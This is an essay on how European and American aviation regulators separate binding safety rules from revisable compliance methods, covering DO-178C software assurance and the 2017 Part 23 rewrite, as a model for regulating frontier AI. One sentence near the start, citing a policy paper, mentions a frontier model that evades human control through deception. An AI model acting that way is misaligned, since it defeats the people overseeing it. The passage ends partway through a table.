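# Aviation's binding rules and revisable compliance guidance as a model for regulating frontier AI

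## How aviation separates binding rules from accepted methods

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States write safety law in layers. The upper layers are binding and state what an aircraft, a manufacturer or an airline must achieve. In the lower layers, the regulator publishes technical methods for meeting those requirements. Companies may use these methods or propose their own, and the regulator can revise the published methods without new legislation.

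This arrangement is relevant to AI because AI development moves faster than legislation. The European Union adopted a general aviation safety law in 2008 and replaced it in 2018, while AI developers change how they train, test and safeguard their models within months. If a statute prescribes a particular test, companies may have to keep running it long after better tests exist. Requiring only good results avoids this problem, but companies and regulators then have to decide case by case what evidence is good enough.

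The problem is most acute for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that are adaptable to many tasks and could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include a model that enables a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, one with catastrophic hacking abilities, and one that evades human control through deception. Because such abilities can emerge without warning, the paper calls for standard-setting that can iterate fast enough to keep up with the technology. Aviation has a roughly similar system, though only some of its layers can be changed quickly.

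### The European layers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU's technical regulator for civil aviation. Its public guide, *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, distinguishes three levels of text.

The top layer is the Basic Regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers adopt and which is binding in its entirety. Its annexes contain the "essential requirements". According to EASA's *Section I* (2018) on airworthiness and environmental protection, aircraft, engines, propellers and parts must comply with those in Annex II. These requirements are binding objectives that state the required result and leave the method open. Changing the Regulation ordinarily takes a new law, but the objectives in the airworthiness annex are somewhat less fixed than their place in the top layer suggests. The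 European Commission, the EU's executive, may amend them by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. It may do so only when technical, operational or scientific developments make a change necessary, and only as far as the Regulation's own aims require.

The Commission adopts implementing rules under the Basic Regulation, and these are also binding. EASA drafts them, and according to EASA's *Section I* (2018) on the Agency's tasks, the Commission may not change the content of technical rules without first coordinating with EASA. Rules on maintenance go through a committee of member-state representatives, while rules on the certification of designs take the form of delegated acts. At EASA's request, the Commission may fine a certificate holder up to 4% of annual income or turnover for infringing the Regulation or the acts adopted under it.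 This fine does not apply to a company that merely declines to follow one of EASA's published methods.

The binding layers contain specific instructions as well as objectives. *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations*, the part of the implementing rules that covers airlines, sets an objective when it requires an operator to identify hazards and manage the risks through a management system that suits its size and complexity. Under the same text, the operator must report an incident within 72 hours, barring exceptional circumstances, and must carry out flight-data monitoring on aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms. Changing either number requires a new Commission act.

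The third level contains texts that EASA adopts alone, and none of them are binding when published. They include certification specifications, which are technical standards for products such as airliners and engines; Acceptable Means of Compliance, or accepted methods, which illustrate how someone can meet a rule; and guidance material, which explains the other texts and gives examples. To change any of these, EASA must consult the member states, publish its draft, consult interested parties widely and answer them in writing. That takes time, but it doesn't require a vote in Parliament or the Council, or an act of the Commission.

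This layer is designed to include industry. The tools listed in EASA's *Article 1* (2018) include detailed technical standards that standardisation and other industry bodies help to develop, and that companies then use to show compliance. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, works this way, and EASA has chosen the same layer for its draft guidance on machine learning.

Companies have less recourse against this layer than against the others. They can appeal individual certification decisions to EASA's Board of Appeal, but the list of appealable decisions leaves out general specifications and accepted methods. Nobody has to follow an accepted method, so this exclusion is easier to defend where companies can practicably comply another way.

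### Following an accepted method, and departing from it

A "competent authority", normally the national aviation regulator, oversees an airline's compliance with implementing rules. If the airline follows EASA's accepted method for meeting a rule, it gains a presumption of compliance, which means the authority asks for no further demonstration and treats the airline as having met the rule unless someone shows otherwise. An accepted method therefore constrains regulators more than airlines, because it cannot create obligations for an airline but commits every national authority to recognise the compliance of an airline that follows it.

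The legal basis for the presumption varies by field. The wording is strongest in the aircrew rules, reproduced in EASA's *ARA.GEN.115 Oversight documentation*, under which anyone who complies with the accepted method has met the related requirements. That provision dates from 2012 and still cites the 2008 law that the present Basic Regulation replaced, which suggests that the middle layer is updated slowly. The corresponding paragraph for airlines, in *Authority Requirements for Air Operations* (2020), has no such sentence and provides only that accepted methods "may be used to establish compliance". EASA's general guidance describes a presumption without drawing this distinction.

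An airline that wants to depart from the method EASA has published needs an alternative method, and even small changes can require one. EASA counts technical differences, but also changes such as adding a field to an EASA form or renumbering whole chapters of the operations manual. Editorial changes do not count.

1. Before changing anything, the airline sends its authority a full description of the method, any revisions to its manuals, and an assessment showing that it will still meet the implementing rules. It has lost the presumption, and the burden of proof rests entirely on the airline. EASA's accepted way of discharging that burden is a documented risk assessment showing a level of safety equivalent to the published method's.
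2. The authority analyses the documents and, if it considers this necessary, inspects the airline.
3. If the method meets the rules, the authority notifies the airline without undue delay and amends its certificate where needed. Only then may the airline start using the method.
4. The authority notifies EASA, with copies of the documents, and informs the other member states.
5. The approval covers that airline alone. A competitor that wants the same method must apply to its own authority, which evaluates it afresh.

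EASA approves the method beforehand only where it is itself the competent authority. According to *Alternative Means of Compliance*, an account of the procedure by the Polish aviation regulator, ULC, EASA assesses methods that a member state has accepted, and publishes its positive assessments. The national authority must have procedures to limit, amend or revoke an approval once it has shown that the method does not comply. EASA can also turn a good alternative into an accepted method through its normal consultation, without changing the rule. Every company may then use that method and be presumed to comply.

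National authorities can write their own alternative methods for the companies they oversee. They cannot require companies to use these instead of EASA's methods, and other authorities do not have to accept them.

The equivalence test in step 1 gives the published method more weight than the word "non-binding" suggests, because even a company that rejects the method is judged against it. If the method is weak or out of date, matching it proves little. An airline that copies the published text gets recognition, while one that proposes its own method has to pay for a safety argument, wait for an answer and risk being refused, so most companies with an ordinary problem would presumably copy the published method.

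Rule-makers can adjust that burden, however. The UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, has a lighter procedure for operators that only have to declare their activity. These operators notify the regulator of the alternative methods they use but do not have to wait for approval.

### How a specification comes to bind one applicant

Certifying an aircraft design works differently from overseeing an airline. For each application, EASA draws up a certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet, and notifies the applicant of it. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the list consists of the certification specifications applicable on the date of application, plus any special conditions. Specifications are generally non-binding, but they bind the individual applicant as part of an agreed certification basis,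 according to EASA's *What is the status of 'Implementing Rules', 'Acceptable Means of Compliance' (AMC)*, an answer written with aerodromes in mind.

EASA can revise the general specification by its own decision, while a manufacturer partway through a project keeps the version it started with. The manufacturer can choose to meet a newer specification instead, but must then also meet any others directly related to it, so it cannot adopt only the convenient parts of a revision.

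Some designs cannot comply with a specification as written. EASA may then accept an alternative if compensating factors provide an equivalent level of safety. If a design cannot meet even the intent of the specification, EASA may let the applicant show by other means that the design directly meets the essential requirements of the Basic Regulation. This is the clearest case of those requirements having a practical effect, because they still bind the applicant when the detailed standard cannot be met.

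EASA must prescribe special conditions for a product when the existing specifications lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for it. This can happen because the design has novel or unusual features, because the intended use is unconventional, or because experience with similar products or a newly identified hazard has shown that unsafe conditions could develop. EASA's guidance gives volcanic ash as an example of a hazard with too little in-service experience. The special conditions must contain the standards EASA finds necessary for a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary specifications. This power lets a regulator approve a new technology before writing general rules for it. But the less a product resembles its predecessors, the harder it is to judge which standards would make it equally safe.

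To get a certificate, the applicant must satisfy the whole list and also show that the design has no feature that makes it unsafe for operation. A dangerous aircraft therefore does not qualify, even if the specifications fail to cover the danger.

EASA decides how closely to check an applicant's tests and calculations by estimating how likely it is that a non-compliance has gone unnoticed and how much harm it could do. The estimate depends on novelty, complexity, the criticality of the design and the applicant's track record. EASA does not recheck every test and calculation, but it keeps the right to review any of the data.

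### The American counterparts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses similar instruments but puts more of the technical detail into binding law.

| Function | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design standards | Certification specifications, which bind through the certification basis | Federal regulations, which bind every applicant they cover |
| Accepted method | Acceptable Means of Compliance | Usually an Advisory Circular |
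| Open questions in one certification project | Certification basis and special conditions | Issue papers, which can lead to special conditions |
| Rule not literally met | Equivalent level of safety | Finding of equivalent safety |

The largest difference is in the first row. American airworthiness standards are themselves regulations, and under eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures* the FAA amends them by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule. The FAA does not need Congress for this, but it does have to amend binding regulations, while EASA can revise its airliner specifications as non-binding text.

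As in Europe, the date of application normally fixes the standards that a design must meet. The online federal code, the eCFR, also limits how old those standards can be. An application for an airliner lasts five years, and one for most other products lasts three, unless the FAA approves a longer period at the outset. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can file a new application or ask for an extension, which moves the reference date forward. If an airliner's maker applied in 2020 and received the certificate in 2028, the design would have to meet standards in force in 2023 or later.

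In an Advisory Circular, the FAA describes one way to comply with a regulation and normally adds that it is not the only way, so an applicant may propose another. Section 21.20 of the code requires every applicant to show compliance and to tell the FAA how it has done so. Unlike the European rules for operators, the section creates no presumption that following a published method amounts to compliance, so American applicants rely on the FAA's practice of accepting its own circulars.

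When a project raises a question that the published texts do not settle, the FAA and the applicant work through it in an issue paper, which records the problem, both sides' positions and the FAA's conclusion. The question may concern the certification basis, an unusual method of compliance or the need for a special condition. An issue paper can be finished as quickly as the two sides can write it, but it applies to only one project and the FAA does not generally publish it, so other companies and the public learn less from it than from a circular.

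Like its European counterpart, the FAA can use a finding of equivalent safety to certify a design that does not meet an airworthiness provision, if other factors compensate by providing an equivalent level of safety. For aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature makes the design unsafe for its category.

American special conditions can be issued on fewer grounds than European ones and are more formal legal instruments. The FAA prescribes them only for novel or unusual design features, not for unconventional use alone. GPO's *What is a special condition?* (2012), from the printed federal code, defines one as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design. Federal law does not require public comment on a rule for a single product. The FAA invites it anyway, as RisingUp's *What public comment procedures does the FAA follow for Special Conditions?* records, though it may wait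 until it issues the final text if prior notice would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft.

A special condition can also apply to later models. When the FAA issued one for the C-series airliner, it specified that the condition would also cover any model later added to the same type certificate if it had the same or a similar novel feature.

### Two claims to test

The case for this structure rests on two claims. The first is that separating rules from methods lets the methods change quickly. EASA has the legal power to replace an accepted method, or write a special condition for a single aircraft, without waiting for a legislature. But someone at the regulator still has to notice that a method is outdated, find people who understand its successor, and take the draft through consultation. The claim fails if accepted methods turn out to go unrevised for as long as statutes do.

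The other claim is that layering keeps the safety objective fixed while the methods beneath it change. Its weak point is that alternative methods, compensating factors and special conditions all depend on an official finding that the new arrangement is as safe as the old one. A run of lenient findings could lower the standard in practice without changing the text of the objective.

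## Airborne software and the DO-178 standard

Aircraft software is a test of both claims, because programming methods have changed a great deal since the first edition of its standard appeared in 1982. RTCA, an American non-profit standards body, publishes the current edition, DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes a technically equivalent text as ED-12C. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes DO-178C as the primary document that EASA, the FAA and the Canadian regulator use for software in aircraft systems.

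### From the airworthiness rule to the standard

Regulation of airborne software starts with section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness standards for airliners, which has a close European equivalent. As Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the rule requires that the worse a failure's effects would be, the less likely it must be. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The rule does not prescribe how to write or test software.

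The manufacturer begins with the whole aircraft. Its engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, and they change the design to remove or limit the worst hazards. Eventually they reach components, such as a fuel-management program, whose internal workings they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for each component instead, and the software team has to show that the code meets them. DO-178C covers this last step. Regulators certify the program only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems.

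The FAA recognises the standard in Advisory Circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017). Like other circulars, it is optional, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

The European counterpart is EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). As in the airline rules, an alternative method must match the safety of the published one, but here EASA itself must approve it for each product.

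Manufacturers, regulators and other experts write the standard together outside government, and non-members pay 250 euros for a copy, according to EUROCAE's *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012). In 2011, Rushby wrote that American law opened the committee meetings to the public. The FAA has since stopped using RTCA as an official advisory committee, as Carey reported in *RTCA Status As ‘Federal Advisory Committee’ To FAA Ends*. RTCA's president told members in March 2026 that RTCA therefore no longer has to respond to recommendations from the US accident investigator, though it intended to, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

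### Levels, objectives and evidence

The safety analysis assigns each piece of software an assurance level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must satisfy.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) | Objectives in DO-178C (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
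| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The 1992 counts come from Rushby. Lynx, a software vendor, gives the total of 71 for the current edition, and practitioners usually quote 69, 62 and 26 for the levels below.

An objective is something the developer must achieve, such as requirements that are accurate and consistent. For each objective, the standard describes activities that can achieve it and evidence that would show it has been met. The developer writes a plan for meeting the objectives, carries it out and keeps the records for the regulator. In the United States, the FAA delegates much of the checking to engineers whom it approves but the companies employ.

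Developers refine the requirements they receive into more detailed ones and then into code, and they keep links between each stage and the next. This traceability lets an engineer find the code that implements a requirement and the tests that check it, or find the requirement that justifies a line of code. Engineers can also use the links to spot functions that are missing because a requirement has no code, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody intended.

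For some objectives, the standard also requires independence, meaning that someone other than an item's developer must check it. More objectives require independence at higher levels. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives in DO-178C, so much of the extra rigour at Level A comes from independence and stricter testing.

### A worked coverage test

Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. If part of the code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

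Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing, when there is weight on the left wheels (A) or the right wheels (B), and the pilot has armed the system (C). The decision is "(A or B) and C". Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage*, a page by a testing-tool vendor, uses the same formula to show how little the weaker criteria require. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, give every condition and the decision both values. But a program with "A and B and C" typed by mistake would pass both tests, and the spoilers would stay down whenever the aircraft landed on only one set of wheels.

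MC/DC needs four tests here:

| Test | A: left wheels | B: right wheels | C: armed | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. Test 1 would also catch the programmer's mistake, because the faulty program would leave the spoilers down. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

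Many developers consider the requirement for modified condition/decision coverage difficult and its cost exorbitant, according to an industry survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The method also assumes that a program's logic lies in its branches. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

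### Editions and supplements

RTCA published the original DO-178 in 1982, DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C on 13 December 2011. EUROCAE dates its version of DO-178C to January 2012, so some sources give that year instead. The gaps between editions grew from three years to seven and then to nineteen.

Work on DO-178C began in 2005 and was due to finish in 2008, according to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012). The committee was instructed to change the core document as little as possible while accounting for more than 15 years of software experience, so it put new techniques into separate supplements. One covers model-based development, in which engineers describe the software's behaviour in a model, often a diagram from which a tool can generate code. Another covers object-oriented programming, which builds programs from units that combine data with the operations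 on it. A third covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software has a given property.

According to the FAA, supplements "add, delete, or modify objectives" of the core text for a particular technique. A developer cannot use a supplement without the core text, and may need several supplements when combining techniques.

Formal methods show why this was necessary. DO-178B already allowed them as an alternative method, but it often described verification in terms of a "test", so developers had trouble getting credit for a proof. Under the supplement, proof can replace some testing if the mathematical model represents the software conservatively and the analysis is sound, meaning that it may raise false alarms but will not miss an error of the kind it looks for. Developers who don't use formal methods can ignore the supplement.

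The supplements avoided a rewrite of the core text, but RTCA published all three on the same day as the new edition, DO-178C, more than six years after work began. The FAA recognised the package in July 2013. EASA followed that September, after a three-month consultation. Its record of the responses lists 122 comments from regulators, professional organisations and companies.

Regulators had quicker ways to deal with new techniques in the meantime. The FAA could settle them project by project in issue papers. EASA could also use certification memoranda, which its *Software Aspects of Certification* calls "living documents" that can be added to as soon as EASA identifies a need. These memoranda are informal guidance and do not have the status of an accepted method.

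Revisions have not come any faster since. A request in 2019 led to work on a supplement for off-the-shelf and open-source software (RTCA, 2024). The supplement was still in progress in June 2026, when an FAA status report listed a new version of AC 20-115 to follow it (FAA, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-117* page gives target dates of June 2029 for a revised document on software tools and June 2030 for a revised model-based supplement. The core text is not among the listed drafts, so it will probably be more than 18 years old by June 2030.

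Other aviation standards have similar delays. RTCA expected to publish 27 documents in 2025 and published 18. Its standard for rechargeable lithium batteries dates from December 2017, and the FAA planned to issue the matching circular at the end of 2026.

The FAA also continues to accept older methods after new ones are introduced. Under AC 20-115D, which it still lists as active, a company can start a new project with its DO-178B processes if it has used them before on certified software of at least the same level, they have no known deficiencies, and it does not change them significantly. This lets experienced teams keep processes that work, but it also allows new software to be developed with a method from 1992. On this evidence, the power to revise guidance without legislation has produced quick answers for individual projects, but the general method has changed about as slowly as a statute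 might.

### What the accident record can prove

The strongest argument for the standard is its safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no case in which investigators blamed a software failure for the loss of an aircraft in passenger service. Rushby reached a similar conclusion in 2011. Both papers predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

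The claim also depends on what counts as a software failure. Daniels cites the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people and destroying the aircraft. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances their writers had not foreseen. Rushby found that essentially all flight-software failures came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178 seems to be very good at making code match its requirements but weaker at catching flawed requirements.

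Critics also object that evidence about process does not measure safety. The airworthiness rule is about how often failures happen, while the standard's objectives are about whether the software is correct, and more critical software just has to meet more of them. Nobody has published defect rates for the different software levels. Daniels cites one comparison, in which Andy German used automated source code analysis and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software.

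Rushby tries to bridge the gap with a simple calculation. Call software "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the probability of failure given imperfection to 1. The development process then has to make imperfection about as unlikely as the failure rate that the rule allows, roughly one in a billion. Rushby doubts that it does. Known incidents suggest that the real failure rate of recent software may be around one in ten million per hour, or worse. Aircraft software is also tested extensively as part of the whole system, which might by itself keep the probability that imperfect software fails below one in a thousand. Dividing the failure rate by this probability gives a probability of imperfection of about one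 in ten thousand. This rough estimate ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per use, but it suggests that the process evidence may provide much less of the assurance than the official target implies.

Experience suggests that the arrangement works as a whole, even if nobody can say how much each part contributes. Rushby credits careful accident investigation, companies with long experience, aircraft makers that supervise their suppliers closely, and designs that change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. This record is a good reason to keep the standard in aviation, but a weaker reason to expect the same results from a similar document in an industry without those conditions. Rushby already worried that outsourcing was eroding them in aviation.

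According to Daniels, companies that want to cut costs argue that some objectives are unnecessary, but a regulator that doesn't know why the standard works could remove one that matters. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify a piece of open-source software to Level D while another verified it to Level C, then B, then A. Comparing the defects found with the effort required would show what each level adds.

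### How often companies depart from the standard

No one appears to have published a count of how often applicants use something other than DO-178C. FAA issue papers are generally not public, and EASA approves alternatives product by product. Bello and colleagues describe DO-178C as the primary document, which suggests that applicants rarely depart from it completely. Companies may more often replace the method for a single objective, which DO-178B also permitted.

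Justifying an alternative method can be difficult because it must satisfy the "intent" of the objective, which the standard mostly leaves unstated. Rushby gives the example of MC/DC, whose obvious purpose is thorough testing. MC/DC also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements, because they must derive the tests from requirements and still reach every branch of the code. It also exposes code that no requirement can reach. A substitute that only tested thoroughly would lose these other two benefits, and the applicant and the regulator might not notice. Rushby therefore recommends publishing the reasoning behind each objective, so that a company proposing a new method would know what it has to match.

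### The Overarching Properties

The FAA sponsored a more general alternative in December 2015, when it invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on reducing the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems to a small set. The result was three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019) sets out in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA report:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, judged against what its stakeholders, the safety assessment and the regulations need.
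- **Correctness:** the product does what that description specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

In the spoiler example, Intent would not be met if the engineers had overlooked a kind of landing in which the wheels carry too little weight to trigger the system. The "A and B and C" mistake would violate Correctness. A leftover test routine that could raise the spoilers in flight would violate Innocuity. Intent directly addresses the flawed requirements that have caused most of the problems in practice, but the properties still depend on stakeholders knowing what they need.

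The working group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the Overarching Properties. Case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies, so the group turned to explicit arguments, in which the applicant explains why the evidence is sufficient. Under DO-178C, the applicant and the regulator start from agreed objectives and discuss how to meet them. With the Overarching Properties, the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives, as Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding*.

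That freedom suits new technology, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever reviews the argument. Rushby notes that an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found the aircraft's safety case worthless. A detailed standard at least gives the reviewer a minimum to enforce.

Holloway presents the properties as an additional route that would leave DO-178C available, and suggests that newcomers could try them by using an existing standard as their process. The report is not official guidance, and Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. Holloway's main support is that sceptics had been challenged since 2016 to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and had not produced one.

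Daw and Holloway list more than a dozen case studies, including one on a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The researchers could establish Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the network's data represented the conditions the network would meet.

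## The 2017 rewrite of the rules for small aeroplanes

Unlike the software methods in DO-178, the technical detail in the design rules for small aeroplanes was binding law for decades. In 2017 the FAA moved most of that detail into accepted methods. The change allows a rare before-and-after test of whether taking detail out of law speeds up certification.

The rules are in Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers aeroplanes that carry up to 19 passengers and weigh up to 19,000 pounds (8,600 kilograms) at take-off.

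### Why Congress ordered a rewrite

The old Part 23 sorted aeroplanes by weight and type of engine, because light aeroplanes had once been simple. When manufacturers began building fast, complex light aeroplanes, the FAA added stricter requirements, often based on the airliner rules. Some of these requirements came to apply to slow, basic aeroplanes too. *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), the FAA's final rule replacing the old text, concluded that certifying a new small aeroplane took excessive time and resources.

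When new equipment did not fit the text of the rules, the FAA also had to process a special condition, an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety, which took time and made costs hard to predict. In 2011 the FAA convened a committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators. The committee reported that companies saw avoiding novel designs as the only way to reduce the business risk of certification. It called the prescriptive requirements a major barrier to putting safety equipment into existing aeroplanes and to building safer new ones. Many of its members stood to gain from looser rules, but an earlier FAA review had also recommended moving the detail into industry standards.

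Congress agreed, finding in the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013* that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old and that regulatory barriers were holding back new designs. The Act told the FAA to set broad safety objectives, replace prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones, and use consensus standards to clarify how particular designs could meet them. The new regime was meant to improve safety and cut costs.

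Congress set a deadline of 15 December 2015 for the final rule. The FAA published it, as Amendment 23-64, a year late, and then delayed its effective date until 30 August 2017 to train staff and write guidance. The FAA had begun reviewing Part 23 in 2008, so moving the detail out of the law took nine years.

### What moved and what stayed

Amendment 23-64 replaced the old categories with one, divided into four levels by number of passengers and two classes by speed. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how the FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, which requires instrument markings to be conspicuous and to indicate their function clearly.

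Some detail stayed in the binding text. The FAA kept its rules on flight recorders because accident investigators need consistent data. It also kept minimum climb gradients, which state how steeply an aeroplane must be able to climb. The committee had looked for a more general requirement, but every candidate was subjective, and the FAA would have had to judge each proposal against the old gradients anyway. The FAA also couldn't think of a new design that would be as safe but fail to meet the gradients. It seems sensible to leave a number in law when it measures the result itself and is unlikely to rule out a good design.

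Other important decisions moved to the lower layer. Air Tractor, which makes agricultural aircraft, asked the FAA to write the required levels of safety into the regulation. The FAA refused because it wanted each project to have a level appropriate to its risk. For analyses of how an aeroplane's systems affect its structure, the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) sets "extremely improbable" at one in 100 million for most small aeroplanes and one in a billion for those with the most passengers. The FAA can therefore change how much risk an accepted method allows without amending the objective. This weakens the claim that layered rules hold safety constant and change only the methods.

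EASA made a parallel change in 2017 with Amendment 5 to CS-23, its certification specifications for small aeroplanes. The two agencies worked on their drafts together, and the FAA adopted EASA's numbering, so that both could accept the same industry standards. They still differed on some points, such as climb gradients, which EASA's draft left to accepted methods. The legal change was smaller in Europe, where the detail was already outside binding law.

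### Stall behaviour before and after

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. If one wing drops, the aeroplane can begin to spin, and near the ground the pilot may not have enough height to recover.

The old rules prescribed flight tests for this. In one, the pilot slowed the aeroplane gradually until it stalled and had to be able to keep it from rolling or yawing more than 15 degrees. Single-engine aeroplanes also had to recover from a short spin or prove resistant to spinning. But pilots kept losing control of aeroplanes that had passed the spin test, often too low for even an experienced pilot to recover. So the FAA decided to aim at preventing loss of control instead.

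The new objective is in section 23.2150 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Stall characteristics, stall warning, and spins*. The detail is in F3180, a standard from the non-profit ASTM International. The last column below gives the text the FAA currently accepts, from its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026).

| Test | Old Part 23 | Binding objective since 2017 | Accepted method, November 2026 |
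|---|---|---|---|
| Stall with wings level | Pilot can prevent more than 15° of roll or yaw | Controllable stall, with a clear warning beforehand | Pilot can prevent more than 20° of roll or heading change (below 25,000 feet) |
| Stall in a turn | Bank stays within 60° into the turn and 30° the other way (90° and 60° in an accelerated stall) | Same objective | Bank stays within 60° into the turn and does not pass wings-level the other way, unless the test pilot judges roll control adequate |
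| Spin, single-engine aeroplanes not certified for aerobatics | Recovery from a spin of one turn or three seconds, or proof of spin resistance | No "tendency to inadvertently depart controlled flight" | "Enhanced" low-speed characteristics, which can include spin resistance |

The limit for a wings-level stall is looser than the old one, while the limits for turning stalls are mostly tighter. The FAA wrote all three accepted texts itself, replacing the ASTM committee's wording, without having to amend the regulation.

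Several manufacturers complained that nobody could tell what "tendency" meant or how to prove its absence. The FAA replied that it had deliberately left the wording open, because a detailed test would shut out new solutions. EASA wanted to allow aeroplanes that lose control gently, but the FAA refused, since any loss of control is likely to be fatal. Optimal Aerodynamics, another commenter, asked the FAA to keep the spin-recovery test until there was more experience with the new approach. It pointed out that aeroplanes that are harder to spin tend to be harder to recover. The FAA accepted that this had been true in the past but dropped the test anyway.

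In 2016 the FAA expected flexibility to bring quick progress. ASTM was developing a matrix that would give manufacturers credit for combining stall warnings, automatic protection and good handling. In May 2025 the FAA still did not accept all the alternatives in the 2021 edition of F3180, and continued to accept the 2016 edition. By November 2026 it had accepted most of the 2025 edition, with changes, but manufacturers that want to use parts of that edition's new section on avoiding loss of control must still propose them for each project. The FAA has also ruled that spin resistance need not depend on a points system, and that systems for arresting an aeroplane's descent do not count towards the requirement.

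### How the FAA accepts a standard

ASTM's Committee F44 writes the standards for small aeroplanes. Its members include manufacturers, industry groups, independent experts, the FAA and other countries' regulators, and they vote on new standards and revisions. The 2013 Act requires bodies like ASTM to be transparent, balance the interests involved and provide an appeals process.

After a committee approves a standard, FAA specialists review the published text against the regulations. The standard becomes an accepted method only when the FAA announces in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which edition it accepts. Later revisions also need FAA acceptance. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020) covered 35 ASTM standards and 65 sections of Part 23. Future applicants can rely on an accepted method unless the FAA formally withdraws it, which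 comes close to a presumption of compliance.

The FAA can accept a standard whole, in part or with changes. In the 2025 notice, it deleted tables that set out which requirements applied to which aircraft, and kept that decision for its own staff. It also declined to accept ASTM's electric propulsion standard for general use, so manufacturers have to propose it for each project. These powers are a check on industry, but they depend on the FAA having enough experts. FAA officials told GAO that they could not send everyone who should attend the committee's meetings, because there were too many subcommittees and too little money.

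ASTM charges for its standards. Abbott Aerospace, an engineering company, argued that the standards would become "de facto law" because they would be the only realistic path to certification. Kestrel, an aircraft manufacturer, objected to a private body turning public guidance into standards and selling them back to industry. The FAA answered that the price was low and that nobody had to buy them. A manufacturer could propose its own method, or use the old Part 23, which was free, except where the new rule was stricter, mainly on stalls and icing. But the FAA also predicted that manufacturers might be reluctant to bypass an internationally accepted method unless they had something new to certify, which, for ordinary designs, is close to Abbott's argument.

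Methods that companies develop themselves create a different access problem, because the FAA treats them as proprietary and publishes only summaries. Some FAA staff told GAO that this could make it hard for other companies to modify an aeroplane, since they might not know how the original manufacturer had met the rules. Such methods were also secret under the old system, but the regulations then revealed more about the design.

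### How long acceptance has taken

The new rule took effect nine months before the FAA had accepted any of the ASTM standards meant to support it. Six editions of F3264, the master standard that points to the detailed ones, have since become accepted methods:

| Edition of F3264 | FAA acceptance | Months since previous acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | May 2018 | n/a |
| 2019 | September 2020 | 28 |
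| 2021 | March 2022 | 18 |
| 2023 | May 2024 | 26 |
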